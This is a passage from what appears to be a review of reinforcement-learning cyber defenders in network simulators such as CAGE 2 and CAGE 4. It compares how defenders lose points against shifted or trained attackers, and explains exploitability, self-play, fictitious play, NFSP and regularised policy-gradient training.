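| B-line | −19.0 (−20.9 to −17.2) | −104.1 (−120.7 to −87.6) | −61.4 (−70.5 to −52.3) |
| Meander | −79.0 (−97.2 to −60.9) | −61.0 (−74.7 to −47.3) | −70.2 (−83.5 to −56.9) |
| Mixture | −40.2 (−47.1 to −33.4) | −79.2 (−86.5 to −71.9) | −60.2 (−65.8 to −54.7) |

The defender trained on B-line lost more than five times as many points to Meander as to B-line. But Meander may simply be harder to stop, and the defender trained on Meander makes it possible to check. Let S(i, j) be the score of a defender trained on attacker i and tested on attacker j. The fall in score then splits into two parts:

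S(old, old) − S(old, new) = [S(old, old) − S(new, new)] + [S(new, new) − S(old, new)].

The first bracket measures how much harder the new attacker is for a defender that has trained against it. The second measures how many points a defender loses by having trained against the wrong attacker. When the attacker changes from B-line to Meander, the score falls by 85.1 points, of which 42.0 come from the harder attacker and 43.1 from the mismatch in training.

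The defender trained on Meander scored 18.0 points lower against B-line than against Meander. This drop understates the effect of the mismatch, which was 60.0 points, because B-line is the easier attacker by 42.0 points.

This calculation depends on how good the comparison defender is. CARDIFF-PPO, the best CAGE 2 entry, lost only about 17 points to Meander in the original simulator. The two simulators differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a better Meander specialist than the one in the table probably exists. If so, a defender trained on B-line instead of Meander loses more than 43.1 extra points against Meander.

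McFadden and colleagues conclude that the defender trained on the mixture beat both specialists in the mixed test, but its lead over the B-line specialist was only 1.2 points, and the two intervals overlap almost completely. Compared with training on B-line alone, mixed training raised the score against Meander by about 25 points and lowered it against B-line by about 21. A defender that immediately recognised its attacker and used the matching specialist policy would average about −40 in the mixed test, far better than either approach achieved.

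A similar failure can occur when the attacker stays the same. In MiniCAGE, the defender normally moves before the attacker at each step. A defender trained in that order lost 17.2 points when tested in the same order and 72.7 when the attacker moved first. A defender trained to move second lost only 15.8 points in that order, so the first defender's larger loss came entirely from the mismatch between its training and test orders. This happened even though no opponent had looked for the weakness.

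This is distribution shift, meaning that the defender meets situations that differ from its training data. Exploitation is narrower because it requires an attacker whose policy depends on the defender's. The CAGE 2 attackers, B-line and Meander, predate these defenders, so defenders in MiniCAGE do worse against an attacker they didn't train on because of distribution shift, not exploitation.

### A less efficient attacker that did more damage

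Distribution shift can hurt a defender even when the new attacker is weaker. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues entered six learned defenders in the CAGE 2 competition, and one took second place. In *Beyond CAGE* (2022), they later tested all six against RandomMeander, a variant of Meander that can attack hosts it has already compromised. RandomMeander wastes turns attacking hosts it still controls, but it can also retake hosts that the defender has cleaned. Scores are averages over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

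| Defender | Meander | RandomMeander |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −972.43 | −794.00 |
| Acts at random | −566.41 | −428.16 |
| Simple Restore rule | −192.62 | −175.22 |
| Multi-Ensemble | −19.45 | −26.83 |
| Ensemble | −19.81 | −26.34 |
| Transfer Learning | −18.24 | −24.68 |
| Transfer Learning with embedding | −24.31 | −26.95 |
| Tuned PPO | −22.82 | −37.54 |
| Hierarchical PPO | −57.89 | −42.08 |

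The three simple defenders did not learn from any attacker, so their scores help measure how harmful each attacker is. All three did better against RandomMeander than against Meander, while five of the six learned defenders did worse, probably because they had adapted to Meander's habits. This explanation is uncertain because retaking cleaned hosts might do more harm to a defender that cleans them well, and the experiment had no defender trained on RandomMeander for comparison. Even against RandomMeander, the learned defenders did far better than the simple ones.

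Changes to the network hurt performance more than this change of attacker did. In one test, Wolk and colleagues swapped the names and operating systems of two enterprise servers without changing the network's structure. Multi-Ensemble's total loss over six test settings rose from 57.14 to 172.3 points, while the Restore rule and the defender that does nothing stayed within a few per cent of their original scores. Wolk and colleagues expect that a defender trained on the altered network would do as well as one trained on the original. If so, nearly all the extra loss comes from the mismatch between the training and test networks.

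### Training against several types of attacker

These six defenders trained against both B-line and Meander, but most were still unprepared for a small variation on Meander. A mixture of attackers may work better if they have different aims and can also learn. *Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2025) tested this in an extended version of Yawning Titan, a simulator that represents a network as a graph of connected machines.

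One type of attacker, modelled on ransomware gangs, was rewarded for controlling at least 80% of the machines. The other, modelled on espionage groups, was rewarded for obtaining the data on a single valuable machine. Both types had the same actions, and both learned alongside the defenders. Two defenders trained against one type each. A third, the alternating defender, faced either type at random in each round of training. A fourth, the hierarchical defender, had a separate policy for each type and a manager that chose between the policies at regular intervals.

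The hierarchical defender had the highest mean reward over both attacker types, 383.28. When Galinkin and colleagues left out the best and worst quarters of the results, the alternating defender came first with −326.01 and the hierarchical one second with −369.52. The two measures probably differ so much because a win earns the defender 5,000 points and wins are uncommon, so a few of them can dominate the mean. The defender trained only on the espionage attacker had the best mean against that attacker but did very badly against ransomware by the second measure.

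Training on both types therefore gave better average scores, but none of the defenders was effective. The highest win rate was 31%, for the alternating defender against ransomware, and no defender won more than 4.6% of its games against the espionage attacker. Galinkin and colleagues partly blame the simulated sensors, which detected 60% of attacks and raised false alarms 10% of the time. Because every defender lost almost every game against the espionage attacker, the results show which defenders did better but give little evidence that any is robust.

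### A more disruptive attacker in CAGE 4

Rice and colleagues tested the two CAGE 4 defenders whose makers had released both code and trained policies. KEEP is the graph-based entry that finished fifth in the competition, and H-MARL Expert is a hierarchical defender by Singh and colleagues. Rice and colleagues' new attacker, Wrecker, has the same actions as the standard one, but they adjusted its probabilities by hand so that it gains full control of hosts sooner, spends more time on disruption and returns more often to hosts it already controls. Each test ran the same 100 simulated networks for 500 steps.

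KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −1115.65, and H-MARL Expert's from −136.43 to −842.76. Both losses were about six times as large as before. Rice and colleagues also tested KEEP against several attackers between the standard one and Wrecker. They kept Wrecker's action probabilities and varied how much weight the attacker gave to hosts under its full control when choosing its next target.

| Attacker | KEEP's score |
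|---|---|
| Standard | −187.32 |
| Wrecker's actions, random choice of host | −316.62 |
| 4% of the weight on controlled hosts | −325.11 |
| 16% | −539.17 |
| 32% | −773.08 |
| 48% | about −928 |
| 64% (Wrecker) | −1115.65 |

Most of the fall came from the choice of hosts. The fall grew steadily, which suggests that the attacker became more harmful in general rather than finding one gap in KEEP's policy. KEEP did better against seven of eight other scripted attackers than against the standard one, with scores as high as −98.52. Changing the attacker therefore does not always lower a defender's score, and a good score may only mean that the new attacker is weak.

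Rice and colleagues continued KEEP's training against Wrecker in three separate runs, and the average gains were 25.5, 72.4 and 109.3 points. These gains are only 3–12% of the 928-point fall, so the part of the fall that comes from training against a different attacker could be small. But the gains may also be small because the training procedure was poor. KEEP's released training program generates 25 episodes for each update and learns from only five of them, and a policy already adapted to one attacker may be hard to retrain for another.

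Much of the damage from Wrecker is avoidable in principle. When Rice and colleagues added a supervising program that could see which hosts the attacker held and order a limited number of Restore actions, KEEP scored −327.54 against Wrecker, an improvement of 788 points. No real defender has such complete information, so this result does not show how well a defender trained on ordinary alerts could do. The loss from the mismatch probably lies between the small gains from retraining and those 788 points, which is too wide a range to settle the question.

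### Random variation and hidden charges

Small differences between CAGE 4 scores can be due to chance. The official evaluation program fixes the random choices of the simulated network but not those of the defender. Rice and colleagues found that the defender's random choices and their consequences accounted for 88.9% of the variation in KEEP's results against the standard attacker and 98.4% against Wrecker.

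An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points against the standard attacker and 32.4 against Wrecker. The first two entries in the CAGE 4 competition were only 4.65 points apart, so their order may be due to luck. The drops in score against Wrecker are far too large to be luck, but some of the gains from further training could be.

KEEP's scores also vary between training runs. Rice and colleagues trained it from scratch with three random seeds, and its final scores against the standard attacker were −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97. The method of choosing actions affects the score even more. KEEP normally draws each action at random from its policy's probabilities. When it always took the most probable action instead, its score against the standard attacker fell from −187.32 to −552.22.

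The simulator also deducts 1 point from the score for every Restore a defender orders, a penalty missing from the reward tables in the challenge's documentation. If a defender orders a Restore while its previous action is still running, the simulator discards the order without an error message but still deducts the point. Both released defenders avoid this by checking whether they are busy. With the check switched off, KEEP lost an extra 99.58 points per episode and H-MARL Expert lost an extra 145.98.

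Even with the check on, Restore penalties make up 41.4% of KEEP's loss against the standard attacker and 27.3% of H-MARL Expert's. They account for 40.3 of the 50.89 points separating the two defenders, so most of H-MARL Expert's lead comes from ordering fewer Restores. Against Wrecker, the penalties make up only 6.6% of KEEP's loss and 4.9% of H-MARL Expert's, so they cannot explain the sharp falls in score.

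### Attackers and defenders trained separately

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can do more harm than a scripted one, even if it never encountered the defender during training. *The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) represents an intrusion as a graph of attack steps, in which completing one step makes others possible. Nyberg and colleagues based the simulated network on one they had built from virtual machines, and produced 30 variants of it.

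An attacker trained with PPO on 15 of the variants, with a penalty for unnecessary steps, scored −301 on average on the other 15, compared with −717 for the best of three simple search methods. The defenders trained against those three search methods, not against the learned attacker. The defenders' score combined the damage from compromised machines with a penalty for cutting off machines or connections to protect them.

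Nyberg and colleagues first tested the defenders against the search methods, with and without errors in the alerts. In the tests with errors, each observable attack step had a 1% chance of being falsely reported or missed, which produced about three false alerts per time step in an average-sized network.

| Defender | No alert errors | 1% alert errors |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −81,009 | −81,336 |
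| Hand-written rule | −6,147 | −61,653 |
| Trained without errors | −6,501 | −62,453 |
| Trained with errors | −9,614 | −60,355 |

The defender trained without errors lost about 56,000 points when they were added. Training with errors would have prevented only about 2,100 points of this loss, so almost all of it came from the problem becoming harder. When the turn order changed in MiniCAGE, the whole loss came from mismatch, so the size of a loss alone isn't enough to identify its cause.

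When Nyberg and colleagues tested the defenders against the learned attacker, every defender's score dropped significantly, though the one trained with errors still did best. The researchers suggest that the learned attacker got past the defences because it moved faster than the search methods and preferred routes with fewer observable steps.

The learned attacker had not trained against these defenders, so it could not have learned their weaknesses. The hand-written rule, which responds to an alert by immediately protecting the affected machine, was not trained against any attacker, so its drop in performance suggests that the learned attacker is more capable. The learned defenders may also have suffered from distribution shift. Measuring that effect would require training another defender against the learned attacker.

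### Attackers trained against a fixed defender

Masukawa and colleagues trained attackers to beat existing defenders. Each attacker's planner, a language model with 7 billion parameters, reads a summary of earlier attacks and writes a plan for a whole episode. A second model, which does not learn, turns the plan into a program that runs in the simulator. Reinforcement learning updates the planner using a reward based on what the attack achieved. They trained a separate planner for each defender, whose policy stayed fixed.

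They compared these attackers with the standard script, an untrained version of the planner, and an attacker trained with PPO against the same fixed defender. The table shows the average scores of the four CAGE 4 defenders. The graph-based defender is a retrained version of KEEP.

| Defender | Standard script | Untrained planner | PPO attacker | Trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based | −202.34 | −498.74 | −311.11 | −2083.68 |
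| H-MARL Expert | −132.63 | −598.09 | −271.88 | −849.85 |
| Second H-MARL version | −940.87 | −1701.01 | −314.52 | −2241.72 |
| Multi-agent PPO | −171.09 | −435.84 | −262.13 | −1716.73 |

The trained planners increased the defenders' losses by an average of 628%, compared with 183% for the untrained planner and 36% for the PPO attacker. Masukawa and colleagues counted failed programs against the trained planner but excluded them for the untrained one, so the comparison understates the effect of training. In Cyberwheel, where the defender's reward is positive, the trained planner reduced it from 4574.59 to 35.70, and the PPO attacker reduced it slightly further, to −66.35.

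The 628% figure averages four percentage increases from very different starting losses. The second H-MARL version had the smallest percentage increase, 138%, because its loss against the standard script was already large. Its loss still grew by about 1,301 points, more than the 717-point increase for H-MARL Expert, whose loss grew by 541%.

Masukawa and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of blind spots in the defenders' policies. Unlike the attackers in the MAL Simulator tests, theirs trained against the defenders they faced, so they could have learned to exploit them. But the planner may also have learned to write attacks that would harm almost any defender. Wrecker, whose probabilities Rice and colleagues set by hand without any search, reduced H-MARL Expert's score to −842.76, almost exactly as low as the trained planner did. The evidence for a specific weakness is stronger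 for the graph-based defender, because the trained planner lowered its score by nearly twice as much as Wrecker lowered that of the released version of KEEP.

One useful test would be to run each trained attacker against the other defenders. A generally harmful attack should hurt all of them, while one that exploits a single defender's habits should do most of its damage to that defender. Another test would be to train a new defender against each attacker and measure how much worse defenders perform against attackers they weren't trained on.

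### Estimating exploitability with a trained attacker

A mismatch cost measures how much better a specialist would do than a given defender against one particular attacker. A defender with a positive mismatch cost is not necessarily exploitable, because exploitability is the amount by which its worst-case loss exceeds the game value. In the two-server game, the equilibrium defender has a mismatch cost of 0.75 against an attacker who always chooses A, but its exploitability is zero. The specialist, who always guards A, has an exploitability of 0.25.

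An attacker trained against a fixed defender gives only a lower bound on that defender's exploitability. Let L(π, σ) be the expected loss of defender π against attacker σ, and let v be the game value. In a zero-sum game,

exploitability of π = max L(π, σ) − v,

where the maximum runs over every possible attacker. A trained attacker, σ̂, is only one of them, so

L(π, σ̂) − v ≤ exploitability of π.

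A defender that guards each of the two servers half the time loses 1.5 on average to the best attack, which is to always choose A. The game value is 0.75, so the defender's exploitability is 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. If training stops when the attacker chooses A only 60% of the time, the expected loss is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.1, and the estimated exploitability is only 0.35. If the attacker were stuck on B, the expected loss would be 0.5, which is below the game value, and the defender would look safer than an equilibrium policy.

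A defender's measured losses can vary greatly with the attacker. Masukawa and colleagues' graph-based defender lost about 109 more points to the PPO attacker than to the standard script, and 1,881 more to the trained planner. A better attacker might do even more damage. Against the second H-MARL version, the PPO attacker did less damage than the standard script it was supposed to improve on. Researchers should therefore judge a defender by its worst result against all the attackers they have, including the scripts.

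Choosing the worst result also tends to exaggerate the damage, though this is a smaller problem. The inequality applies to the true expected loss, but an average over a limited number of episodes may be too high or too low, and the worst of many averages is likely to be one that overstates the loss. When Rice and colleagues repeated their test of H-MARL Expert against Wrecker, the six averages ranged from about −843 to −916. Researchers can correct for this exaggeration by choosing the worst attacker on one set of episodes and measuring its effect on a separate set.

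The game value is also unknown in a simulator as large as CAGE 4, so even a very harmful attacker does not give a figure for exploitability there. Researchers can instead measure how much the attacker gains by switching from its current policy, σ₀, to the trained one:

L(π, σ̂) − L(π, σ₀).

This is a lower bound on the most the attacker could gain by switching, and calculating it does not require the game value. Masukawa and colleagues measured increases of this kind, with the standard script as σ₀. Their planners maximized a separate reward for successful attack steps, so a planner that maximized the defender's loss directly might have done more damage.

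The damage a trained attacker does is a lower bound on the defender's worst case. If the damage is small, the defender may be robust, or the attacker may have failed to learn. One way to tell is to train the same kind of attacker against a defender with a deliberate weakness. If the attacker misses that weakness, its failure against other defenders is not good evidence that they are safe.

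## Self-play and fictitious play

Training a new attacker against a finished defender can reveal the defender's weaknesses but does not fix them. Self-play includes the learning attacker in the defender's training. The methods differ mainly in which of the opponent's policies, past or present, each side trains against.

### Plain self-play

The simplest version has four steps:

1. The attacker and the defender start with random policies.
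2. They play a batch of episodes against each other.
3. Each side updates its policy from its own observations and rewards, for example with PPO.
4. They return to step 2 with the new policies. When training ends, the researcher keeps the final pair.

Both sides learn independently here, so their policies can cycle as they do in the two-server game. Training can also fail when one side falls too far behind the other to learn anything.

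Thomas Kunz and colleagues encountered this problem in *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*. The defender sees which of the network's ten machines the attacker controls, and can wipe a machine, block or allow traffic, and stop or start services. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, plus 5,000 points if less than 60% of the network stays available. Each agent trained for 300,000 steps, in episodes of up to 2,000 steps.

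The first defender trained in self-play faced a weak attacker. The attacker scored 6 points per episode against this defender, and also scored only 6 on a network with no defender, where an attacker trained alone scored about 320. Early in training, the defender kept shutting down too much of the network, and each time this ended the episode before the attacker could get far. By the time the defender had learned to avoid the penalty, the attacker was too weak to make progress.

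Kunz and colleagues then let episodes continue after the defender broke the availability rule. The new attacker scored 96.4 against its training partner. It is unclear how good this attacker was, because the paper gives its score on an undefended network as 309.7 in one table and 117.9 in another.

They also compared the new defender with one trained against an attacker that chose valid actions at random. The test attacker had learned with A2C, another policy-gradient method, on an undefended network.

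| Defender | Attacker's score (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| None | 320.6 ± 34.1 |
| Trained against a random attacker | 127.1 ± 52.1 |
| Trained in self-play | 98.5 ± 22.6 |

The self-play defender did better on average, but the last two intervals overlap. The other defender had trained only against random attacks, so the result does not show that a learning opponent is better to train against than a strong fixed one. Nobody trained a new attacker against either defender. Kunz and colleagues saw signs of overspecialisation in early follow-up work, where a defender trained against a PPO attacker did well against that attacker but poorly against an A2C one.

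### Opponent pools

In plain self-play, a defender can forget how to stop an old attack once the attacker abandons it, and the attacker can then return to it. An opponent pool keeps old policies in use:

1. At regular intervals, the training program saves a copy of each side's policy.
2. At the start of each episode, the learner's opponent is either the latest policy or a randomly chosen copy.
3. The learner updates its policy from the episode, while the saved copies stay as they were.

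Suppose half the attackers in the pool for the two-server game always choose A and half always choose B. The defender faces an attack on A half the time and learns to guard A. If it had trained only against the latest attacker, and that attacker always chose B, it would have learned to guard B, a far more exploitable policy.

The pool helps, but the defender still learns a fixed choice that an attacker can exploit. Pools do not always stop the cycling either. Hammar and Stadler used one in 2020, and training still oscillated in one of their three scenarios.

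### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, also trains each side against the opponent's past. The difference is that it keeps the average of all the policies a side has learned, instead of the last one:

1. Each side starts with any policy.
2. Each side finds a best response to the average of the opponent's past policies.
3. Each side adds its response to its own history.
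4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, and the result is each side's average policy.

In the two-server game, the defender guards A if more than 25% of past attacks were on A. The attacker chooses A if the defender has guarded it less than 75% of the time. The table starts with both sides choosing A, and an indifferent side repeats its last choice.

| Round | Defender guards | Attacker attacks | Share of rounds guarding A | Share of rounds attacking A |
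|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | A | B | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | A | B | 100% | 33.3% |
| 4 | A | B | 100% | 25% |
| 5 | A | B | 100% | 20% |
| 6 | B | B | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| 7 | B | B | 71.4% | 14.3% |
| 8 | B | A | 62.5% | 25% |
| 9 | B | A | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| 10 | A | A | 60% | 40% |
| 100 | A | B | 82% | 29% |
| 1,000 | A | B | 75.8% | 28.5% |
| 10,000 | A | A | 74.9% | 25.9% |

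The averages approach the equilibrium of 75% and 25% in gradually shrinking swings. The exploitability of the defender's average policy is 0.45 after ten rounds and 0.07 after 100, and stays below 0.014 for the last 800 rounds.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of the average policies in fictitious play tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. The theorem does not cover the latest policies. In this game they are always fixed choices, while the equilibrium is a mixture. After 10,000 rounds the defender's latest policy is to guard A every time, and a few hundred rounds earlier it was to guard B every time. A researcher who kept only the latest policy would lose the benefit of the method.

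In a longer game, the defender plays the average policy by picking one of its past policies at random before the episode and following it to the end. Picking again at random at every step would produce different behaviour, as it would for the attacker that chose between B-line and Meander.

Fictitious play can converge slowly even when the best responses are exact. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, ran 512 rounds of it on a version of the board game Hex with nine cells and hidden moves. The resulting policy's exploitability was still 0.19, on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. A form of counterfactual regret minimisation, which adjusts the policy separately at each decision point, reached 0.001 in the same number of rounds. Fictitious play takes even more computation in a network simulator, because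 each best response requires a full training run.

### Fictitious play in CybORG

*Competitive Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (McDonald, 2023) applied the idea to a reduced version of the CAGE network with three user machines, an operational host and an operational server. The attacker has 12 steps and cannot disrupt the server before step 8. It gains whatever the defender loses under the usual CAGE reward, so the game is zero-sum.

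McDonald ran the procedure twice, for 100 generations each, once to find a good defender and once to find a good attacker. In the first run, each generation began by training a new defender with PPO against attackers drawn from the whole pool. A new attacker then learned to exploit that defender and joined the pool. This differs from standard fictitious play, in which the attacker would respond to the average of all past defenders. A generation took about half an hour on one machine, so a full run took roughly two days. Each new defender needed at least 113,000 games.

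The first trained attacker scored 56.2 points. By the later generations, attackers trained against the latest defender typically scored a little over 5. In the second run, defenders typically held the latest attacker below 4. At equilibrium, both figures would equal the game value. The gap suggests the policies were still exploitable, although part of it may come from the agents acting on a short summary of past events instead of their full history.

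The sample games contain a network version of the two-server problem. Suppose the attacker has just gained a foothold on the operational server. It can escalate to root access or exploit the server again. The defender can restore the server or leave it alone, and the defender's action takes effect first. If the attacker always escalates, the defender can restore the server immediately and waste the attacker's turn. But if the defender always restores, the attacker can exploit the server again every turn and collect a point for each Restore. Early generations moved between these fixed choices, while later ones chose at random between them.

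Progress slowed as the pool grew. The newest attacker supplied 10% of the training games at generation 10 but only 2% at generation 50, so each improvement had less influence than the last. Training also exposed flaws in the simulated game. The defender never found a use for Analyze, because the free alerts gave it enough information, and only 7 of its 16 actions mattered. McDonald, Li and Al Mallah (2024), in *Finding the Optimal Security Policies for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, conclude that fictitious play gradually reached near-optimal behaviour. However, they used a deliberately simple network, so the result does not show that the method would work on the full CAGE 2 network.

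### Neural fictitious self-play

Storing every past policy and training each new one from scratch is expensive. In 2016 Johannes Heinrich and David Silver introduced neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which replaces the stored policies with a second neural network. Each side has a best-response network and an average network, and training works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, each side decides which network to follow. It usually picks the average network and occasionally, perhaps 10% of the time, the best-response network.
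2. Each side stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains its best-response network on it by Q-learning. The opponent mostly plays its average policy, so the network learns a response to that average.
3. When a side follows its best-response network, it also records each situation and the action it took. This second store keeps a random sample from the whole of training.
4. Each side trains its average network to predict the recorded actions.
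5. At the end of training, the researcher keeps the average networks.

The replay buffer can discard old steps because a best response should reflect the opponent's current average. The second store must cover the whole history, or the average network would imitate only recent responses. Both networks are approximations, so Robinson's theorem gives a reason to expect the method to work but does not guarantee that a particular run will.

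### Learning when to respond to an intrusion

A general method such as NFSP has to search a very large set of policies. *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022) reduced the search by modelling intrusion response as an optimal stopping game, in which each side decides only when to act. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) developed the model further and tested it on an emulated network of 31 devices.

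In each 30-second step, both players choose "stop" or "continue". The attacker's first stop begins the intrusion and its second ends it. The defender has seven stops, each of which triggers the next measure in a fixed order. The first revokes user certificates, the second blocks suspicious addresses, the next four drop traffic that sets off various classes of alert, and the last blocks the gateway for everyone. The defender loses points for each step of an intrusion it ignores and for each measure it takes when there is no intrusion, and gains points for acting during one. The game is zero-sum. The attacker sees everything, but the defender sees only a weighted count of alerts, from which it calculates its belief b that an intrusion is under way.

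Hammar and Stadler prove that, against any given attacker policy, the defender has a best response with a simple form. When it has l stops left, it acts if

b ≥ αₗ, where α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ … ≥ α₇.

The threshold rises as the defender uses up its stops. For example, it might revoke certificates at a 30% belief that an intrusion is under way, but block the gateway only at 80%. The proof requires a higher alert count to be at least as strong evidence of an intrusion as a lower one. Measurements from 23,000 steps on the emulated network fit this assumption almost perfectly.

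The attacker's best response also uses thresholds if the defender is more likely to act the more strongly it believes an intrusion is under way, and always acts when it is certain. The attacker waits while the defender's probability of acting is above one threshold, and abandons an ongoing intrusion when that probability is above another. The equilibrium is still mixed in general, so each side chooses at random among policies with different thresholds.

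Threshold Fictitious Self-Play (T-FP) uses these results to learn only 7 numbers for the defender and 14 for the attacker:

1. Each side starts with random thresholds.
2. To find a best response, the program shifts all of one side's thresholds slightly in random directions, then shifts them the opposite way. It simulates both versions against the opponent's current mixture and moves the thresholds towards the better one.
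3. After many such moves, it adds the resulting thresholds to that side's history.
4. Each side's new policy is to draw one set of thresholds at random from its history.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the estimated exploitability is small.

One training run took about five hours. In four runs, estimated exploitability fell to a small value and levelled off after about 100 rounds. NFSP converged much more slowly on the same game, which Hammar and Stadler attribute to T-FP's use of the thresholds.

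They compared the T-FP defender with two fixed rules on the emulated network. One rule acted on any alert, tended to use up all its measures before an intrusion began, and blocked nearly all traffic from legitimate clients. The other acted after Snort, a widely used intrusion detector, had dropped 100 packets. Intrusions lasted three steps on average with the Snort rule and two with the T-FP defender, which blocked slightly more client traffic. Both fixed rules did worse as the attacker learned, while the T-FP defender improved.

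This is stronger evidence than a simulation alone, since the emulated attacker ran real scans and exploits. But the attacker learned only when to begin and end an intrusion. During the intrusion it picked commands at random from a fixed list, so it could not learn to target whatever the defender neglected. T-FP is efficient because this game leaves out the choice of target, and the two-server game consists entirely of that choice.

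### An attacker with new actions

An attacker may also acquire tools that did not exist when the defender was trained. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) adds two attacker actions to CAGE 2. One floods a machine with traffic, which disrupts its services but also stops the attacker from advancing there. The other is a stealthy exploit that the defender detects 10% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary exploit.

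No script existed for an attacker that used these actions well, so Potteiger and colleagues had to train one. Because the usual CAGE 2 reward gives an attacker little guidance on a long plan, they wrote a behavior tree, a diagram that breaks a task into ordered stages and tracks which are complete. In the version with both new actions, the attacker first earns rewards for flooding at least three machines. It then earns rewards for moving from the user machines to an enterprise server and on to the operational server, and for disrupting that server repeatedly. The attacker's policy also receives the current stage as an input.

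Attackers were trained with PPO against two fixed defenders, CARDIFF-PPO and a version of KEEP. The table shows the share of steps in which the attacker disrupted the operational server. B-line and Meander never disrupted it.

| New actions | CARDIFF-PPO, usual reward | CARDIFF-PPO, behavior tree | KEEP, usual reward | KEEP, behavior tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Flooding | 4% | 61% | 0% | 43% |
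| Stealthy exploit | 7% | 72% | 14% | 71% |
| Both | 24% | 67% | 15% | 63% |

In the first row, the attacker had no new actions, yet after training against CARDIFF-PPO, the competition winner, it could disrupt the server in two-thirds of all steps. Against an attacker trained with the usual reward, the same defender would have looked almost safe. The weaknesses that a trained attacker exposes therefore depend heavily on its reward.

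Potteiger and colleagues then retrained KEEP against a mixture of the learned attacker, B-line and Meander. KEEP's score against the attacker with both new actions improved from −894.1 to −39.7, and that attacker no longer disrupted the server. Its scores against the other two attackers fell modestly, from −14.9 to −21.2 against B-line and from −16.8 to −18.8 against Meander.

The attacker did not learn during this retraining, and nobody trained a new one against the adapted defender, so the study covers one response by each side. Such retraining is useful when a specific new tool appears, but it does not show that the defender became less exploitable. In the two-server game, for example, a defender that switches from always guarding A to always guarding B stops the latest attack but becomes more exploitable.

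### The case for regularised policy gradients

Fictitious play takes a lot of computation, and Rudolph and colleagues argue that it may also be unnecessary. They suggest that plain self-play with PPO has a bad reputation partly because researchers tuned it poorly, in particular by giving the agents too little reward for randomness.

This reward is usually a multiple, λ, of the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probabilities. It is largest when all actions are equally likely. Let p be the defender's probability of guarding A and q the attacker's probability of attacking it, with x = p − 3/4 and y = q − 1/4 as before. With an entropy bonus for both sides, the gradient steps in the two-server game become

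x′ = x + η[4y + λ ln((1 − p)/p)],

y′ = y + η[−4x + λ ln((1 − q)/q)].

The new terms pull each policy back towards 50%, and the pull strengthens as a policy approaches 0 or 100%. With a step size of η = 0.05 and no bonus, the policies spiral outwards. With λ = 0.1, they spiral inwards, and their distance from the resting point shrinks by about 18% per circuit. With λ = 0.01, the pull is too weak to stop the outward spiral at this step size.

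The bonus also moves the resting point. With λ = 0.1, the defender ends up guarding A 77.4% of the time and the attacker attacks it 28.1% of the time. The defender's exploitability there is only about 0.02, and the final policy can be used without averaging over past policies. Reducing λ during training brings the resting point closer to the equilibrium, provided the step size shrinks too.

Rudolph and colleagues took their idea from magnetic mirror descent (MMD), a method from 2023. At each update, MMD chooses the policy π that maximises

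E[q(A)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_old).

Here q(A) is the estimated value of action A, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term favours valuable actions. The second keeps the policy near a reference policy ρ, known as the magnet, and the third limits the size of the update. PPO has counterparts to all three terms. Its clipping limits the size of the update, and an entropy bonus acts much like a magnet that gives every action the same probability.

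Theory supports this approach, with some reservations. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that MMD is guaranteed to converge only to an equilibrium of the regularised game, so some exploitability remains. A related method, R-NaD, converges to a Nash equilibrium by periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that a policy-gradient method in self-play gets close to such a regularised equilibrium at some point in training, though not necessarily at the end.

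To test the idea, Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms on five games: a version of liar's dice, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and nine-cell Hex in which players do not see each other's moves. These games have between 6 and 27 million distinct situations in which a player may have to act, but a program can calculate exploitability exactly. The researchers tried 50 settings for each algorithm on each game, then ran the best five again with ten new random seeds. The study took about 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each.

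PPO, MMD and a third general policy-gradient method did best and were about equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and PSRO, a double oracle method, was mostly uncompetitive. The best entropy coefficients were between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in popular libraries range from 0 to 0.01.

This seriously challenges the usual account of why independent learning fails. Kunz and colleagues trained their agents with Stable-Baselines3, where the default regularisation coefficient is zero. Stronger regularisation might have improved their results and reduced the oscillations in Hammar and Stadler's experiment, but neither study tested this. The challenge does not extend to defenders trained against a fixed attacker, because both players learned throughout Rudolph and colleagues' experiments.

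Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that four of their five games are similar to one another and that they tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO. Preliminary runs suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving after 10 million steps. They list intrusion response as a possible application, but none of their games involves a computer network.

The result may not carry over to network simulators, partly because most actions there are bad at any given moment. A CAGE 2 defender has 145 actions, and an entropy bonus rewards it for spreading probability across all of them. If that leads it to restore a healthy machine in 2% of steps, it loses about 2 points in a 100-step episode, where the best defenders lose only about 14 against B-line.

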